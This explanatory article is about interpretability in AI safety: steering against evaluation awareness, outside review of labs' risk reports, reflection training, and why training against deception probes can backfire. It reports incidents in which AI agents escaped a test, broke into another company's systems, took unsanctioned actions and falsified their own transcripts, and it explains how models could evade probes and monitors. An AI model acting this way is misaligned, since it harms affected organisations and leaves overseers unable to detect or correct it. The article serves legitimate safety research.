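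Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind took this result to mean that the original tests had measured evaluation awareness instead of alignment (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, and pointed out that even the worst steered version did no worse than the previous model, which misbehaved about 11 percent of the time. The figures fit Anthropic's milder interpretation better, because the steered model misbehaved only 8 percent of the time even with the directions that had the largest effect.

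A developer can infer from such an experiment that the model's good behaviour depended partly on something the direction represents, which is a good reason not to take the original score at face value. But the steered score doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use, because steering may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. If steering doesn't change the model's behaviour, the developer still has to check that the suspicion went away, preferably with a tool that wasn't used to choose the direction.

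The inference is simpler for capabilities than for alignment. Steering might make a model misbehave by damaging its judgement, but such damage is very unlikely to help it solve hard problems. If a model's score on such problems rises from 40 to 70 percent when researchers steer it away from evaluation awareness, it almost certainly had the ability already. If the score stays at 40 percent, the model may lack the ability, or the steering may have failed to remove whatever was holding it back.

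### How laboratories use the readings

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would work on specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It used the Sonnet 4.5 case to explain the change. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, such as suppressing evaluation awareness, where success would be evidence of progress towards the larger goal.

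The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly measuring how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few features they needed. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it was never clear what a better score on these measures meant. The team learned more by testing the prediction that probes built on sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data. That prediction turned out to be largely false. One commenter objected that major scientific discoveries often come from curiosity and can't be planned around their expected use. The team does not rule out that more ambitious work could succeed, and it still allows exploratory projects.

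Anthropic described a similar shift a year later. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that its interpretability team had moved from a long-term effort to understand models fully to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gave was that models' written reasoning now reveals less. He cited Mythos 5.2 and an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason was the growing need to investigate incidents in which models had attacked real systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions.

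Investigators still find such incidents mostly by searching text. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Recording and interpreting activations on that scale would be far more expensive. Internal readings are more practical once investigators have a few transcripts to explain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), for example, concerns nine of 43 test runs in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations. Lindsey says his team worked on both assessments, and that such cases often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

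Anthropic's formal safety arguments also involve both capability and alignment. The section on misaligned models in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The stated limitations include that these capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes. Better silent reasoning would presumably weaken the claim about covert capabilities, since a model that writes down less of its reasoning leaves less for a monitor to catch.

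### What can outsiders check?

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that section of the *Risk Report* in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

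Reviewers with this kind of access can check whether the argument is coherent and whether the evidence it describes supports its conclusions. They would need to run the model and inspect its activations, or at least have Anthropic run tests they had specified in advance, to check whether a reading was accurate, whether the researchers left out contrary readings, or whether a different control would have changed the result.

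METR's access has varied between reviews. In March 2026, it received an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with some other materials, for its review of that report. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). This arrangement did not apply to METR's October review of the *Risk Report*, because METR had agreed to do that review earlier.

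Reviewers can get more access without the public seeing more evidence. METR had a higher level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR could still disclose which conclusions depended on redacted material.

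Reviewers sometimes have no internal readings to check. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry notes that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

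Transcripts were a weak source in this case because the agents had researched how to falsify them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better falsifications it had missed. Activations recorded at the time would have provided evidence that did not depend on what the agents wrote. That evidence might have been of limited use, though, because the DeepMind team had acknowledged that most interpretability methods struggle with large models acting as agents over long chains of thought.

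### Training a model through its reflections

Researchers can also use what they learn about a model's internals to change it. Anthropic's J-lens research suggested that models reason silently with representations of things they might later say. If so, training a model to say something in one possible continuation of a conversation should change how it reasons in the others.

Anthropic tested this with counterfactual reflection training. Suppose an agent is partway through a task and might exaggerate its progress. During training, someone interrupts and asks the agent to reflect, and it learns to answer with ethical principles that apply to the situation. The training never shows it how to finish the task honestly. The researchers then test whether it behaves better when nobody interrupts.

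The experiment on fabricated software bugs described earlier showed such an improvement. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" also appeared in the J-lens during uninterrupted tasks. Ablating the directions for words related to ethics and reflection undid about 83 percent of the improvement. This supports the idea that the representations a model uses to talk about its principles can also guide what it does.

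However, the training makes the J-lens harder to interpret. The word "honest" in an ordinary model's readout might mean that the model was considering whether to tell the truth. In the retrained model, the word may appear because training made the model ready to talk about honesty in that situation. Researchers could still tell that the training had worked because they measured the model's behaviour separately.

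### Training against a reading

A more direct approach would be to penalise a model during training whenever a probe detects deception. But the model could learn to avoid triggering the probe while still deceiving people. Suppose an activation has two numbers, both 3 when the model is about to deceive someone and both 0 when it isn't, and the probe reads only the first. Training could reduce the penalty by making the model honest, which would give (0, 0). It could also produce (0, 3), where the model still deceives but gets the same probe score as an honest model.

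Which outcome is more likely depends on how hard each is to learn, and a falling probe score can't show which has happened. Henry cites work in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero. They needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training, but a developer that trains a model against its own probe has both.

Choosing between finished models can cause a milder form of the same problem. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest suspicious readings, it may have picked the most honest version or the one whose dishonesty the tool is worst at detecting. The more versions it compares, the more likely it is that the chosen version scored best partly because of the tool's errors.

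Using a reading to find the cause of a problem is less risky than rewarding the model for producing different activations. Explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations led researchers to badly translated training examples, which they could then correct. Developers can also keep some tools out of training and model selection and use them only for a final check, but this protection weakens if they keep retraining until the model passes.
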